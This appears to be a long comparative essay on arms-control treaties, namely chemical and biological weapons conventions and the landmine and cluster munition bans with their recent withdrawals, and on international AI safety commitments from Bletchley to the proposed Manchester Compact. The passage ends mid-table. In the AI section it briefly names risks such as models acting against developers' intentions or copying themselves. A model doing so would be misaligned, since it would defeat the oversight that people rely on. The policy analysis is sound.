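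The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. It bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons, even in retaliation. Its inspectors belong to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

| | Biological convention | Chemical convention |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 189 | 193 |
| Routine inspections | None | Declared military sites and chemical plants |
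| If a state suspects another | Complaint to the Security Council | Inspection at short notice, which the suspect has no right to refuse |
| Trade with non-members | No special limits | Banned for the most dangerous chemicals, restricted for others |

The trade limits gave outsiders a reason to join, as the Montreal Protocol's had. Members may not supply non-members with nerve agents or their closest precursors. Since 2000 the ban has also covered a second list, which includes chemicals with ordinary uses, such as thiodiglycol, which is used to make both inks and mustard gas. American chemical companies warned that they could lose $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect.

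Eight states declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, most of it Russian or American. The convention required them to destroy these stocks by 2007, with a possible extension to 2012, and Russia and the United States missed both dates. Russia finished in 2017. McLeish and Lentzos report that by October 2019 inspectors had verified the destruction of 97.3 percent of the most dangerous category. The United States destroyed the last of its stock in July 2023. Congress had already ordered the destruction of most of that stock in 1985, so the treaty was only partly responsible. Russia had no such law, and Western governments helped to pay for its disposal plants.

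The inspectors have had less success with states that cheat. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after its army killed hundreds of people with sarin near Damascus and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, which other states shipped out and destroyed. But it had not declared everything, and its forces went on to use chlorine and, in 2017, sarin again. Russia then vetoed the renewal of the joint UN and OPCW team that had blamed Syria for attacks. The convention's members need only a two-thirds majority to make decisions, so in June 2018 they were able to let the OPCW itself name those responsible, by 82 votes to 24. They suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. No member has ever used the strongest power the negotiators created, which is to demand a short-notice inspection of another member.

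Smaller chemical attacks have continued elsewhere. In 2018 Russian agents poisoned a former spy in England with a novichok nerve agent, and the treaty's members responded in 2019 by adding such agents to its controlled lists, the first additions since the treaty began. The United States has also accused Russia of using the choking agent chloropicrin against Ukrainian troops.

### Why only one treaty has inspectors

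An army needs tonnes of gas for a battle, and making it takes large plants and leaves traces that chemists can find years later. A laboratory can grow bacteria from a single vial in days, using the same equipment that makes vaccines, and can destroy them before inspectors arrive. This is probably the most important difference between the two kinds of weapon, though it is one of degree. In 1995 UN inspectors in Iraq traced tonnes of imported growth medium, more than any hospital could have used, and forced the government to admit a biological weapons programme. But those inspectors had powers that the Security Council had imposed on a defeated country.

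The industries also took opposite sides on inspections. Chemical companies wanted to distance themselves from poison gas, and from the late 1980s they helped design inspections and let officials rehearse them in working factories. Drug and biotechnology companies feared visitors would steal valuable strains and processes, and American firms lobbied against random visits.

The military value of gas delayed a ban for two decades, but it also made governments insist on checking one another before they disarmed. Western governments valued biological weapons less, so they accepted a promise without checks. The end of the Cold War removed much of the reason for keeping gas and allowed inspectors into Russia for the first time. It created the same opportunity for biological weapons, but chemical negotiators already had twenty years of drafts, while formal talks on a biological protocol began only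 in 1995.

### Did the weak treaty block a stronger one?

One explanation for the late start is that the 1972 convention had already banned biological weapons, so governments were under little pressure to study how to verify the ban until 1991. Chemical weapons remained an open problem, which led to a much better treaty. Mahley's remarks in 2001 support this explanation. After rejecting the protocol, he pointed out that states still had a duty not to have biological weapons. Because the ban was already in place, the United States could refuse inspections and lose little. If it had refused them in the chemical talks, it would have had no ban at all.

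The opposing claim that nothing stronger was available is convincing for 1972. The Soviet Union rejected foreign inspectors on its territory until the late 1980s and was planning to cheat. Waiting for a combined treaty would have left even open biological programmes lawful for another twenty years. The convention also gave Western governments a legal basis for confronting Moscow after Pasechnik defected.

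For the 1990s that claim is weaker, because the chemical treaty shows how much governments would then accept. A combined negotiation might have produced biological inspections too. It might also have stalled over them, because the American objections about secrecy and detection would have applied just as much to a first treaty. The weak convention probably made inspections easier to refuse, but the nature of the weapon and industry opposition would have made them hard to obtain anyway. The convention also did not block the chemical treaty. Its members had promised to keep negotiating on gas, and they did.

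### How much the ban on use achieved alone

The Geneva Protocol had some influence even on governments outside it. During the Second World War President Roosevelt called gas "outlawed by the general opinion of civilized mankind", although the United States did not ratify the Protocol until 1975. But he also reserved the right to use gas in reply. Fear of retaliation explains the restraint of the European armies at least as well as the Protocol does. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, Japan used it in China, and Iraq later used it against Iran, all against opponents who could do little in return.

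Those breaches eventually led governments to strengthen the ban. In 1987, during the Iran–Iraq war, the UN Secretary-General gained a standing power, based on the Protocol, to investigate alleged uses. In 1989 a conference in Paris reaffirmed the ban, and governments came to accept that it also covers civil wars. In 1998 the statute of the International Criminal Court made the use of gas a war crime. Most lawyers now hold that the ban on use binds every state, including those that never joined the Protocol.

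Zanders also argues in *A tale of two anniversaries and the future of biological weapons control* (2025), published by the verification group VERTIC, that governments that had promised not to use the weapons first found it harder to justify paying for them, and that today no state will admit to an offensive biological programme. This is evidence of a strong taboo, but the Soviet Union also admitted nothing while it built its weapons. The record on use is better. No party to the Protocol has broken its ban on using biological weapons. Japan spread plague in China during the Second World War, but it had signed the Protocol without ratifying it. However, few armies have wanted to use germs, and the ban on gas, which several did want to use, has failed repeatedly.

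## Landmines and cluster munitions

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a soldier or civilian steps on it or comes near it, even twenty years after a war. In the 1990s, governments tried both a weak, broad agreement and a strong, narrow one on these mines at almost the same time. A treaty that included the major military powers limited how armies could use them. Other states then left that forum and wrote a complete ban without the largest powers.

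### Limits the large powers accepted

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980 is a short general treaty with a separate protocol for each type of weapon. Its mine protocol forbade armies to aim mines at civilians or scatter them indiscriminately, and required them to record pre-planned minefields. The protocol hardly applied to civil wars, such as those in Angola and Cambodia, and it gave members no way to check one another's compliance.

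The members revised the protocol in talks that ended in May 1996. They extended it to civil wars, banned mines that metal detectors cannot find, and required mines laid outside marked and guarded fields to destroy or disable themselves. A state could delay the last two rules for nine years, and China, Pakistan and Russia did. The talks worked by consensus, and the states that used mines most would not accept more, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Governments have not tightened the protocol's rules on mines since, and in 2006 they failed to agree on a protocol for anti-vehicle mines.

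The same conference did agree in October 1995 to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, its one outright ban. The United States had just cancelled its own programmes, and no army depended on such lasers. The United States, Russia, China and India eventually joined the protocol.

### How the Ottawa talks worked

In October 1996 Canada invited governments that wanted a full ban to a conference in Ottawa, and 50 states and 24 observers came. At the close, Canadian foreign minister Lloyd Axworthy invited them to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty.

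Only governments that had endorsed the aim of a total ban could take full part in the final negotiation, in Oslo in September 1997. Two-thirds of the participants could adopt the text, so no state had a veto. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a coalition of private groups, worked throughout with governments that supported a ban. The ICBL and its coordinator, Jody Williams, shared that year's Nobel Peace Prize.

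The United States asked at Oslo for an exception for Korea, another for mines that protect anti-tank mines, an optional nine-year delay, and a right for states to withdraw during a war. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign. The treaty also rules out reservations.

On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty, which took effect on 1 March 1999. It needed ratification by any 40 states, whereas the nuclear test ban treaty needs ratification by 44 named states. Finnemore and Sikkink used the landmine ban as an example of their tipping point. About 60 states, a third of the world's total, supported a ban by May 1997, and about twice as many signed the treaty that December.

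| | Amended CCW mine protocol (1996) | Ottawa Convention (1997) |
|---|---|---|
| Using mines | Allowed, with limits on type and place | Banned |
| Stocks | States may keep detectable mines | States must destroy them within four years |
| Mined land | States must clear it after the fighting, with no fixed date | States must clear it within ten years, unless the members extend the deadline |
| Members today | Just over 100 | 162 |
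| United States, Russia, China and India | All members | None are members |

The stricter treaty has more members, so its strictness did not keep most states away. But it covers a smaller share of the world's remaining mines, because the states that hold most of them have not joined.

### The record in numbers

ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the yearly survey by the campaign's research arm, counts 94 members that have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all. Greece missed its 2008 deadline and Ukraine its 2010 deadline, and both still hold mines. Clearance has been much slower than the treaty requires. Of the 32 members that still had mined land to clear, 26 had been working on it for 20 years or more. But the number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999, according to Global Rift, to 57 in 2024. The clearance charity Mines Advisory Group (MAG)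 reports in *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) that teams cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines in 2025.

More than 50 states have produced anti-personnel mines, and about 40 have stopped. ICBL-CMC still lists twelve as producers, none of which has joined the Mine Ban Treaty. Only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be making or developing mines now, but the other eight have not promised not to produce them in the future.

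Recorded casualties have fluctuated since 1999. The campaign recorded more than 9,000 people killed or injured in 1999, about 3,500 in 2013, and more than 9,000 again in 2016. It recorded 6,929 in 2025, the most since 2020, and at least 1,955 of those people died, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026). About half of the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which never joined the treaty, based on the country figures in ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

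These totals are a poor measure of the treaty's effect. They include casualties from unexploded bombs and shells, which the treaty does not cover, and from improvised mines. The treaty does cover improvised mines, but they are mostly the work of armed groups, which cannot join a treaty between states. In 2024 improvised mines caused 2,077 casualties. Factory-made anti-personnel mines caused 1,540, three times as many as in 2020. Since 1997 at least 70 armed groups have promised to stop using mines, but ICBL-CMC found no new promises between January 2024 and October 2025.

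### Did the ban change states outside it?

Several large powers outside the treaty have partly complied with it. The United States has not laid mines on a large scale since the 1991 Gulf War, and it stopped making them in the 1990s. Egypt, Israel and Nepal have also stopped production without joining. Open trade in anti-personnel mines nearly ended. Earlier surveys by the campaign put non-members' stocks at about 160 million mines in 1999 and below 50 million two decades later, but most of the difference comes from a lower figure for China, and the 1999 figure was an estimate.

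Some of this restraint came before the treaty, which weakens the claim that the treaty caused all of it. The United States banned exports in October 1992, five years before the treaty, and Israel and Russia announced export limits in 1994. By then the campaign was under way, and armies were losing interest in a weapon that also endangers their own advancing troops. Together they may have produced the restraint as well as the treaty.

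American policy is the best evidence for a separate effect of the treaty. The political scientist Adam Bower argued in 2017 that the treaty had become a standard even for governments that rejected it. In June 2022 the Biden administration promised not to help anyone do what the Ottawa Convention forbids, except on the Korean peninsula. Biden adopted the treaty's terms as his rule although he had never submitted it to the Senate. But the rule depended on the president. The first Trump administration had loosened the previous limits in 2020, and Biden broke his own rule in November 2024 by announcing that he would send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine.

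States outside the treaty also used mines when they thought they needed them. India and Pakistan mined long stretches of their border during their 2001–2002 crisis. Between mid-2024 and October 2025, ICBL-CMC found new mine use by Russia, Myanmar, Iran and North Korea.

Russia's conduct also tests the CCW, because Russia is bound by the amended protocol, which requires air-dropped mines to self-destruct. ICBL-CMC reports that Russian drones have dropped PMN-4 mines, which it lists without a self-destruct device, and have scattered other mines over residential areas of Kherson. Both practices appear to break rules that Russia accepted. Joining the weaker agreement did not restrain Russia in a large war.

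### A repeat with cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of bomblets. Many do not explode on landing and then act like mines. In November 2006 the CCW's members refused to start negotiating a ban. Norway invited willing states to Oslo three months later, and in May 2008 they adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin. It took effect in August 2010. MAG (2026) describes the convention as inspired by the Ottawa treaty, and the 2017 nuclear prohibition treaty followed a similar strategy.

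The cluster munitions treaty has about 110 members, some 50 fewer than the mine ban. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Ukraine are outside it, as are several European members of NATO, including Poland, Greece and Turkey. Armies valued cluster munitions more than landmines because they can hit troops and vehicles over a wide area. The drafters let members fight alongside states that use cluster munitions, to make membership easier for American allies. By the end of 2023 the members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, nearly 1.5 million munitions containing 179 million bomblets.

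In 2011 the United States and others tried to add a protocol to the CCW that was weaker than the 2008 treaty. It would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and let states keep using many others for up to twelve years. Supporters said it would cover the states that held most of the world's stocks. About 50 governments, mostly members of the 2008 treaty, objected that it would give new legal cover to weapons they had just banned, and the talks failed. The treaty had not brought in the large powers, but its members could block a weaker agreement among them. It is hard to say whether this helped civilians, because the protocol might have removed many of the oldest and least reliable munitions, or the large powers might have used it as permission to keep the rest.

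Russia had used cluster munitions in Ukraine since the start of its invasion, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023. In August 2026, *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Yusupov, 2026) reported new threats of states buying and spreading cluster munitions.

### The withdrawals

Lithuania was the first state to leave either treaty. It gave notice in September 2024 that it would leave the cluster munitions ban, and its exit took effect in March 2025. That month the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, and Finland followed in April. All five cited the threat from Russia.

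| State | Notice given in 2025 | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August | 20 February 2026 |

These were the first exits in the treaty's history, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). Membership peaked at 166 in December 2025 and is now 162, after the five left and Lebanon joined. Finland, Lithuania and Poland have indicated they will start producing mines.

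The treaty's exit clause probably encouraged them to hurry. A state can leave on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the notice runs out, it stays bound until the war ends. A government that fears an invasion therefore has to leave while it is still at peace. The drafters included this rule because they wanted the ban to hold when armies were most tempted to break it. The Finnish prime minister said that his country faced no immediate military threat and that leaving would let it prepare.

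Ukraine could not use this exit, since it was already at war. On 18 July 2025 it notified the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty until the war ends. It relies on a rule of treaty law that lets a state suspend some treaties after a fundamental change of circumstances. Ukraine argues that when it joined, it was counting on the security assurances that Russia, Britain and the United States had given it in 1994. ICBL-CMC answers that the treaty forbids mines "under any circumstances", and that Ukraine knew when it joined that this included wars started by others. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025), several states have formally objected to the suspension. The legal objection is strong, since a ban that each state could suspend when attacked would bind mostly states at peace. The military argument also has some force, since analysts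 cited in The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025) thought that mines could help slow the Russian advance.

Ukraine apparently began using mines before it announced the suspension. ICBL-CMC collected videos and interviews in which Ukrainian soldiers describe dropping mines from drones, some of them made with 3D printers in small workshops. According to ABC News, the group concludes in its 2026 report, published in November, that Ukraine has been using mines.

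Other members have done little in response. At least 22 of them criticised the five exits, but the treaty has no penalty for leaving, and ICBL-CMC called the general reaction "relatively muted". Clearance aid also gives members little leverage. Ukraine received $252 million in 2024, a third of the world total, and donors also pay for clearance in states that never joined, such as Laos.

Another dispute, between two members, has tested the treaty. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia of laying new mines on their border, where several Thai soldiers had lost limbs. Cambodia says the mines are old. The treaty has no permanent inspectors, so Thailand sent its complaint through the UN Secretary-General. Cambodia replied in October, but the dispute remained unresolved.

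### Did the norm spread mainly where mines were not needed?

The list of states that stayed out suggests that the landmine treaty mostly drew states with little need for mines. Thirteen states abstained year after year on the General Assembly's resolution supporting the treaty, until Russia began voting against it. They include India and Pakistan, the two Koreas, Israel, Egypt, Syria, Iran, Russia and the United States. Most of them have a hostile border or keep troops on one. Most treaty members had no reason to expect a land invasion, so the ban required little of them beyond destroying old stocks.

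Some members did give up something they valued. Greece and Turkey, which had mined the border between them, joined on the same day in 2003. Finland and Poland joined only in 2012, and each destroyed about a million mines, Finland after joining and Poland mostly beforehand. The treaty required the most change from members like these, and it has worked poorly among them. Greece still has part of its stock, and Finland and Poland have left.

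But military need does not fully explain the exits. The Finnish armed forces wrote in 2022 that they did not see anti-personnel mines as a critical capability. Latvia's commander opposed withdrawal in January 2024, saying that other weapons worked better, and Estonia's commander said in December 2024 that there was no need to leave. Their governments decided to leave only months later. They may have wanted to signal resolve to Russia, or to keep every option open as they watched the war in Ukraine. Until then all five had voted for the yearly resolution and condemned Russia's mines, so their public support for the ban did not reliably predict whether they would keep it under threat.

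## International commitments on AI, 2023 to 2026

Governments and companies have published about a dozen international texts on AI since 2023, and these have required very little so far. Only one is a treaty, and its rules hardly apply to the laboratories that build frontier AI. It is easy for a government to support a text until the text requires something, as the exits from the landmine treaty showed. Three years is too short to judge the whole series, but long enough to see which promises became stricter and which companies kept theirs.

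### Two agreements at Bletchley

In November 2023 Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed its declaration, which warned of the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", according to the Institute of Export & International Trade. Bird & Bird's *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park* reports that the United States and China both signed. The signatories listed "unintended issues of control" among the dangers, meaning that a model might act against its developers' intentions.

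The Bletchley Declaration contains almost no commitments that an outsider could check. The signatories agreed that developers of frontier AI had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, but set no standard or deadline. The chair's summary, published by the UK government, reports that participants saw a "narrow window" for action because considerably more powerful models were expected the next year.

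On the summit's second day, a smaller group without China went further than the declaration. Ten governments, the European Union and the leading Western AI companies agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release. About a year later, in late 2024, the British and American safety institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The companies could still refuse access, but the agreement changed what they did, which is hard to show for the declaration.

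The Group of Seven had moved in the same direction a few days earlier with a voluntary code for AI developers. The group's guiding principles, published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, ask organisations not to build or release systems that "pose substantial risks to safety, security, and human rights". The code asks companies to test their models, work towards reporting incidents, and assess risks such as models copying themselves or training other models. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, opened a public reporting scheme for the code, and about 20 organisations filed reports in the first round. The scheme strengthened the code, though companies fill in the forms themselves and nobody audits the answers.

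### What the companies promised at Seoul

At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. The framework had to define the level of risk the company would consider intolerable and explain how it would test its models and keep their risks below that level. Each company also promised not to develop or release any model whose risks it could not keep below that level.

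The Seoul pledge went clearly further than Bletchley had six months earlier, and outsiders could check part of it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, counted 12 published frameworks at the end of 2025. The eight signatories without one included all three Chinese companies and France's Mistral. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit, so the pledge can have prompted at most nine of the 12.

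The frameworks are also thin. Lily Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 in late 2025 against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Most companies had set no measurable limit on risk and had not specified when they would pause development, which was the central promise at Seoul. The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, and they apply to the documents rather than to the companies' conduct. But a company that had copied the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 52 percent.

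Companies' conduct has been mixed. xAI published a draft framework in time for the Paris summit, missed its own deadline for the final version, and finished it in August 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its first safety report on the model until some weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise, which Google denied. The dispute is hard to settle because the commitments require transparency but do not specify when a company must publish its test results.

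Companies set their own limits, so they can also relax them. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to let it lower its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training a model if it could not guarantee adequate safety measures in advance, arguing that stopping alone would not help while competitors continued. Both companies were responding to the free-rider problem, which separate promises do not solve and which is the usual reason for wanting an agreement.

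Outsiders still struggle to check what the companies do. In November 2026 the British MP Liam Byrne told the prime minister that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about it, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. METR had reviewed Anthropic's claim that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR's best guess in October was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards and training.

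Lawmakers have done more to strengthen the Seoul promise than later summits have. A California law passed in September 2025 requires the largest developers to publish a framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state, with fines for breaches. The European Union's code of practice, published two months earlier, sets similar duties for companies that choose to use it to comply with the EU's AI Act. Most leading Western developers signed the code, though Meta refused. The Declaration of Helsinki gained force in much the same way, when regulators and journals began to require what it had only recommended.

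### Wider texts with fewer duties

The third summit, in Paris in February 2025, moved away from safety. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The statement praised the earlier summits and noted the companies' commitments but did not name the companies that had missed their deadline. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* judged that the appetite for significant regulation appeared to have declined.

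The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement from the 2025 Paris AI summit, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President Vance warned at the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

In February 2026 about 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States, China and Britain, endorsed a declaration at a summit in Delhi. In its passage on safety, they recognised the importance of security and of voluntary measures led by industry. Companies also made new promises to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages, neither of which concerns catastrophic risk. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said at the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of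 AI, but the United States could endorse the declaration because it required so little.

| Text | Testing | Incident reports | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 code, October 2023 | Companies should test inside and with outsiders | Companies should work towards them | Self-copying models listed as a risk |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Developers have a strong responsibility | No commitment | Loss of control named as a risk |
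| Seoul company pledge, May 2024 | Companies test before release, and use outside tests "as appropriate" | No specific commitment | No development or release above the company's own risk limit |
| Paris, February 2025 | Earlier pledges noted | No commitment | No specific commitment |
| Delhi, February 2026 | Voluntary industry measures | No commitment | No specific commitment |
| Manchester Compact, proposed November 2026 | Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | Developers report quickly | People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in |

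The G20's Carolina Principles of September 2026 continued this trend. Members that adopt them agree to invest in basic research and help companies bring new technology to market. Kratsios told the ministers' meeting that adopting them would not mean harmonising laws or standardising regulators (Gökkoyun, 2026, *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı*). The accompanying statement also warned against overly strict rules on emerging technology such as AI, according to RYT9's *G20 เห็นพ้องหลักการส่งเสริมนวัตกรรม AI เตือนกฎเข้มงวดเกินไปอาจฉุดเทคโนโลยี*. Many of the same governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration three years earlier, when they wanted action within a narrow window.

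China accepted the G20 text but wanted something quite different. Its delegate, vice commerce minister Jiang Chenghua, called for a global governance system with broad consensus and for the United Nations to be the main channel for setting standards, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). China and the United States agreed on research and investment, which neither had opposed, but did not resolve their disagreement over global rules.

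### A treaty and a panel

The only binding text is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the first day, and Japan and Canada signed later. Parties must assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights and, where appropriate, require testing before first use. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members. A year after it opened, more than a dozen governments had signed but none had ratified it.

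The convention's exemptions matter more for frontier AI than its slow start. States need not apply it to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. For private companies, each state may either apply the convention's duties directly or take other measures with the same aim. A laboratory that trains a dangerous model and uses it only internally would therefore fall largely outside the convention.

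In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly agreed by consensus to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military AI. The panel assesses evidence and may not prescribe policy. But when the Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, 117 states voted for them and the United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel could still reduce disagreement about the risks of AI, as monitoring reduced disagreement about air pollution in Europe.

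### Human control returns in the autumn of 2026

In September, about 20 countries and the European Union called for advanced AI to stay under meaningful human oversight and for talks on an international institution that could set common standards (El Khyat 2026, *World leaders want AI to remain under human control*). Supporters included Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The statement revived the concern about control from Bletchley and added the idea of an institution. El Khyat's list of supporters includes neither the United States nor China, the two states whose support matters most.

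The United States and China have made two narrow bilateral agreements on AI. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. Neither agreement lets one side inspect the other.

Meanwhile, companies were drafting principles with King Charles. He gathered AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private policy discussions, published the ten Dumfries House Principles on 4 December. Most are broad, such as "AI must serve human beings and the environment". A more specific one allows only people to decide to take a life, find someone guilty, or refuse a person treatment or liberty, according to *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia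 and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026).

It is unclear whether any company has signed the Dumfries text. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* cites a BBC report that Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signed it. But Faisal reports that the document does not list any signatories, and the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says only that the companies took part in the work, and that the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system". Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) suggests that campaigners could later quote the principles against a company that ignored them. That would be easier if the companies had signed and if the principles included anything as specific as Seoul's deadline for publishing a framework.

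The White House made a firmer arrangement with American companies in September, when it agreed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the major developers. In December its AI task force set dates for parts of it. LaCasse reports that companies must have internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December, and internal controls and independent compliance committees by 31 January 2027. The leading developers have had safety teams for years, so that requirement changes little for them, but the independent committees could be a larger change. Nobody has announced a penalty for missing the dates. These are the first deadlines for companies since Seoul, and they come from the government that has most firmly opposed international oversight.

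### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always be able to control AI. He proposed four "guardrails" as the basis for the Manchester Compact that Britain wants from the G20. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and Burnham suggested some might work inside the laboratories. The fourth is a general aim that AI should be a force for good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

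Incident reporting and independent checks are duties that outsiders could verify, and they go beyond anything in the summit declarations. But other governments have yet to accept the proposed compact, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026), and Burnham called its four principles the start of a conversation. The Prime Minister's Office said that the AI Security Institute, the British body that tests frontier models, would publish details of new standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami.

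Burnham gave reasons that had little to do with the earlier texts. The institute had just written to him that AI companies were using AI to build their next models. It believed, with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them. He also told the committee that public bodies and companies had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He said some people in the laboratories had told the government that intervention was needed.

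The Bletchley summit deserves some credit, because Britain founded the institute at about the same time and Burnham praised his predecessor Rishi Sunak for it. Without the institute, Burnham would have depended more on the companies for information. But Britain founded it on its own initiative, and the declaration did not oblige any other signatory to do the same.

### Disagreement over how to proceed

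Britain presents its G20 presidency as a chance to write rules that every major power could accept. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports that Burnham hopes to be an "honest broker" between the United States, China and the European Union. Politico described the plan as a coalition of the willing, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026). Britain would first seek consensus on technical standards for developing advanced AI. Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who used Britain's last G20 presidency to rally rich countries behind stronger regulation after the 2008 financial crisis.

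The G20, however, works by consensus, and its members include the United States and China. A coalition of the willing could do without them, but it would leave out the countries where companies build nearly all frontier AI. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, published by the think tank Chatham House, argues that Britain can lead on guardrails against loss of control but needs both countries on board. The record since 2023 supports that view. Both countries signed the texts agreed at Bletchley, in Delhi and at the G20, but none of those texts created a duty that either country found inconvenient.

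An earlier Chatham House paper, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), is more pessimistic. It argues that rapid progress towards global governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis, once the consequences of inaction become too severe. The events of the autumn partly fit this argument. The cyberattacks and the institute's warning changed Britain's policy within months, and Burnham admitted that he had needed persuading even to appoint a separate AI minister to his cabinet. But they have not yet persuaded Washington to accept global rules, which President Trump rejects, according to *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026). Trump has called warnings of existential danger a "HOAX", though he has acknowledged some risks from AI, and the commitments his task force is enforcing resemble parts of Burnham's list.

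American officials can reasonably argue that this is enough for now. Most of the leading developers are American, so a national arrangement covers more of the world's frontier AI than a statement by 20 countries without the United States. But it does not cover Chinese developers, and a later president could drop it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell objects to relying on companies at all. Thesis9 quotes his view that recent cyberattacks show companies cannot go on acting as though they alone decide what happens. Burnham made a similar point in September, saying that governments, not technology companies, must make the biggest decisions (Koopman 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*).

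Britain, however, has not yet bound its own developers. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that it will seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. By contrast, the countries that pressed hardest for the Montreal Protocol had first restricted CFC spray cans at home, and Britain's law on embryo research gave other governments a model. Seeking agreement first also takes time. The G20's leaders will not meet under British chairmanship until November 2027, and Thesis9, citing Politico, reports that Burnham thinks waiting until then would be too slow.

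## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The AI commitments are three years old, while the other first texts in the table below are 29 to 101 years old. "First real strengthening" means the first later step that added a duty outsiders could check, even if a different group of states wrote it as a separate treaty.

| First text | Members at first and now | First real strengthening | What set it off | Did outsiders lose by staying out? | Did behaviour change? | Who left |
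|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of Helsinki, 1964 | 82 medical associations by 2008, 114 now | Committee review, 1975 (11 years) | Probably American practice since 1966 | Yes, once regulators and journals insisted | Yes on consent and review, less on publishing results | The FDA, 2008 |
| Oviedo Convention, 1997 | 29 states by 2015, 31 in 2025 | Cloning ban, 1998 (9 months) | Dolly the sheep | No | Little on embryos and genes | Nobody |
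| Vienna Convention on ozone, 1985 | Too few to take effect until 1988, 198 now | Montreal Protocol, 1987 (2 years) | A date set in 1985, and American pressure | Yes, through trade limits | Yes, a near-total phase-out | Nobody |
| Climate convention, 1992 | Nearly every state throughout | Kyoto targets, 1997 (5 years) | The convention's own review clause | No | Emissions grew more slowly, largely for other reasons | Canada (Kyoto), United States (Paris) |
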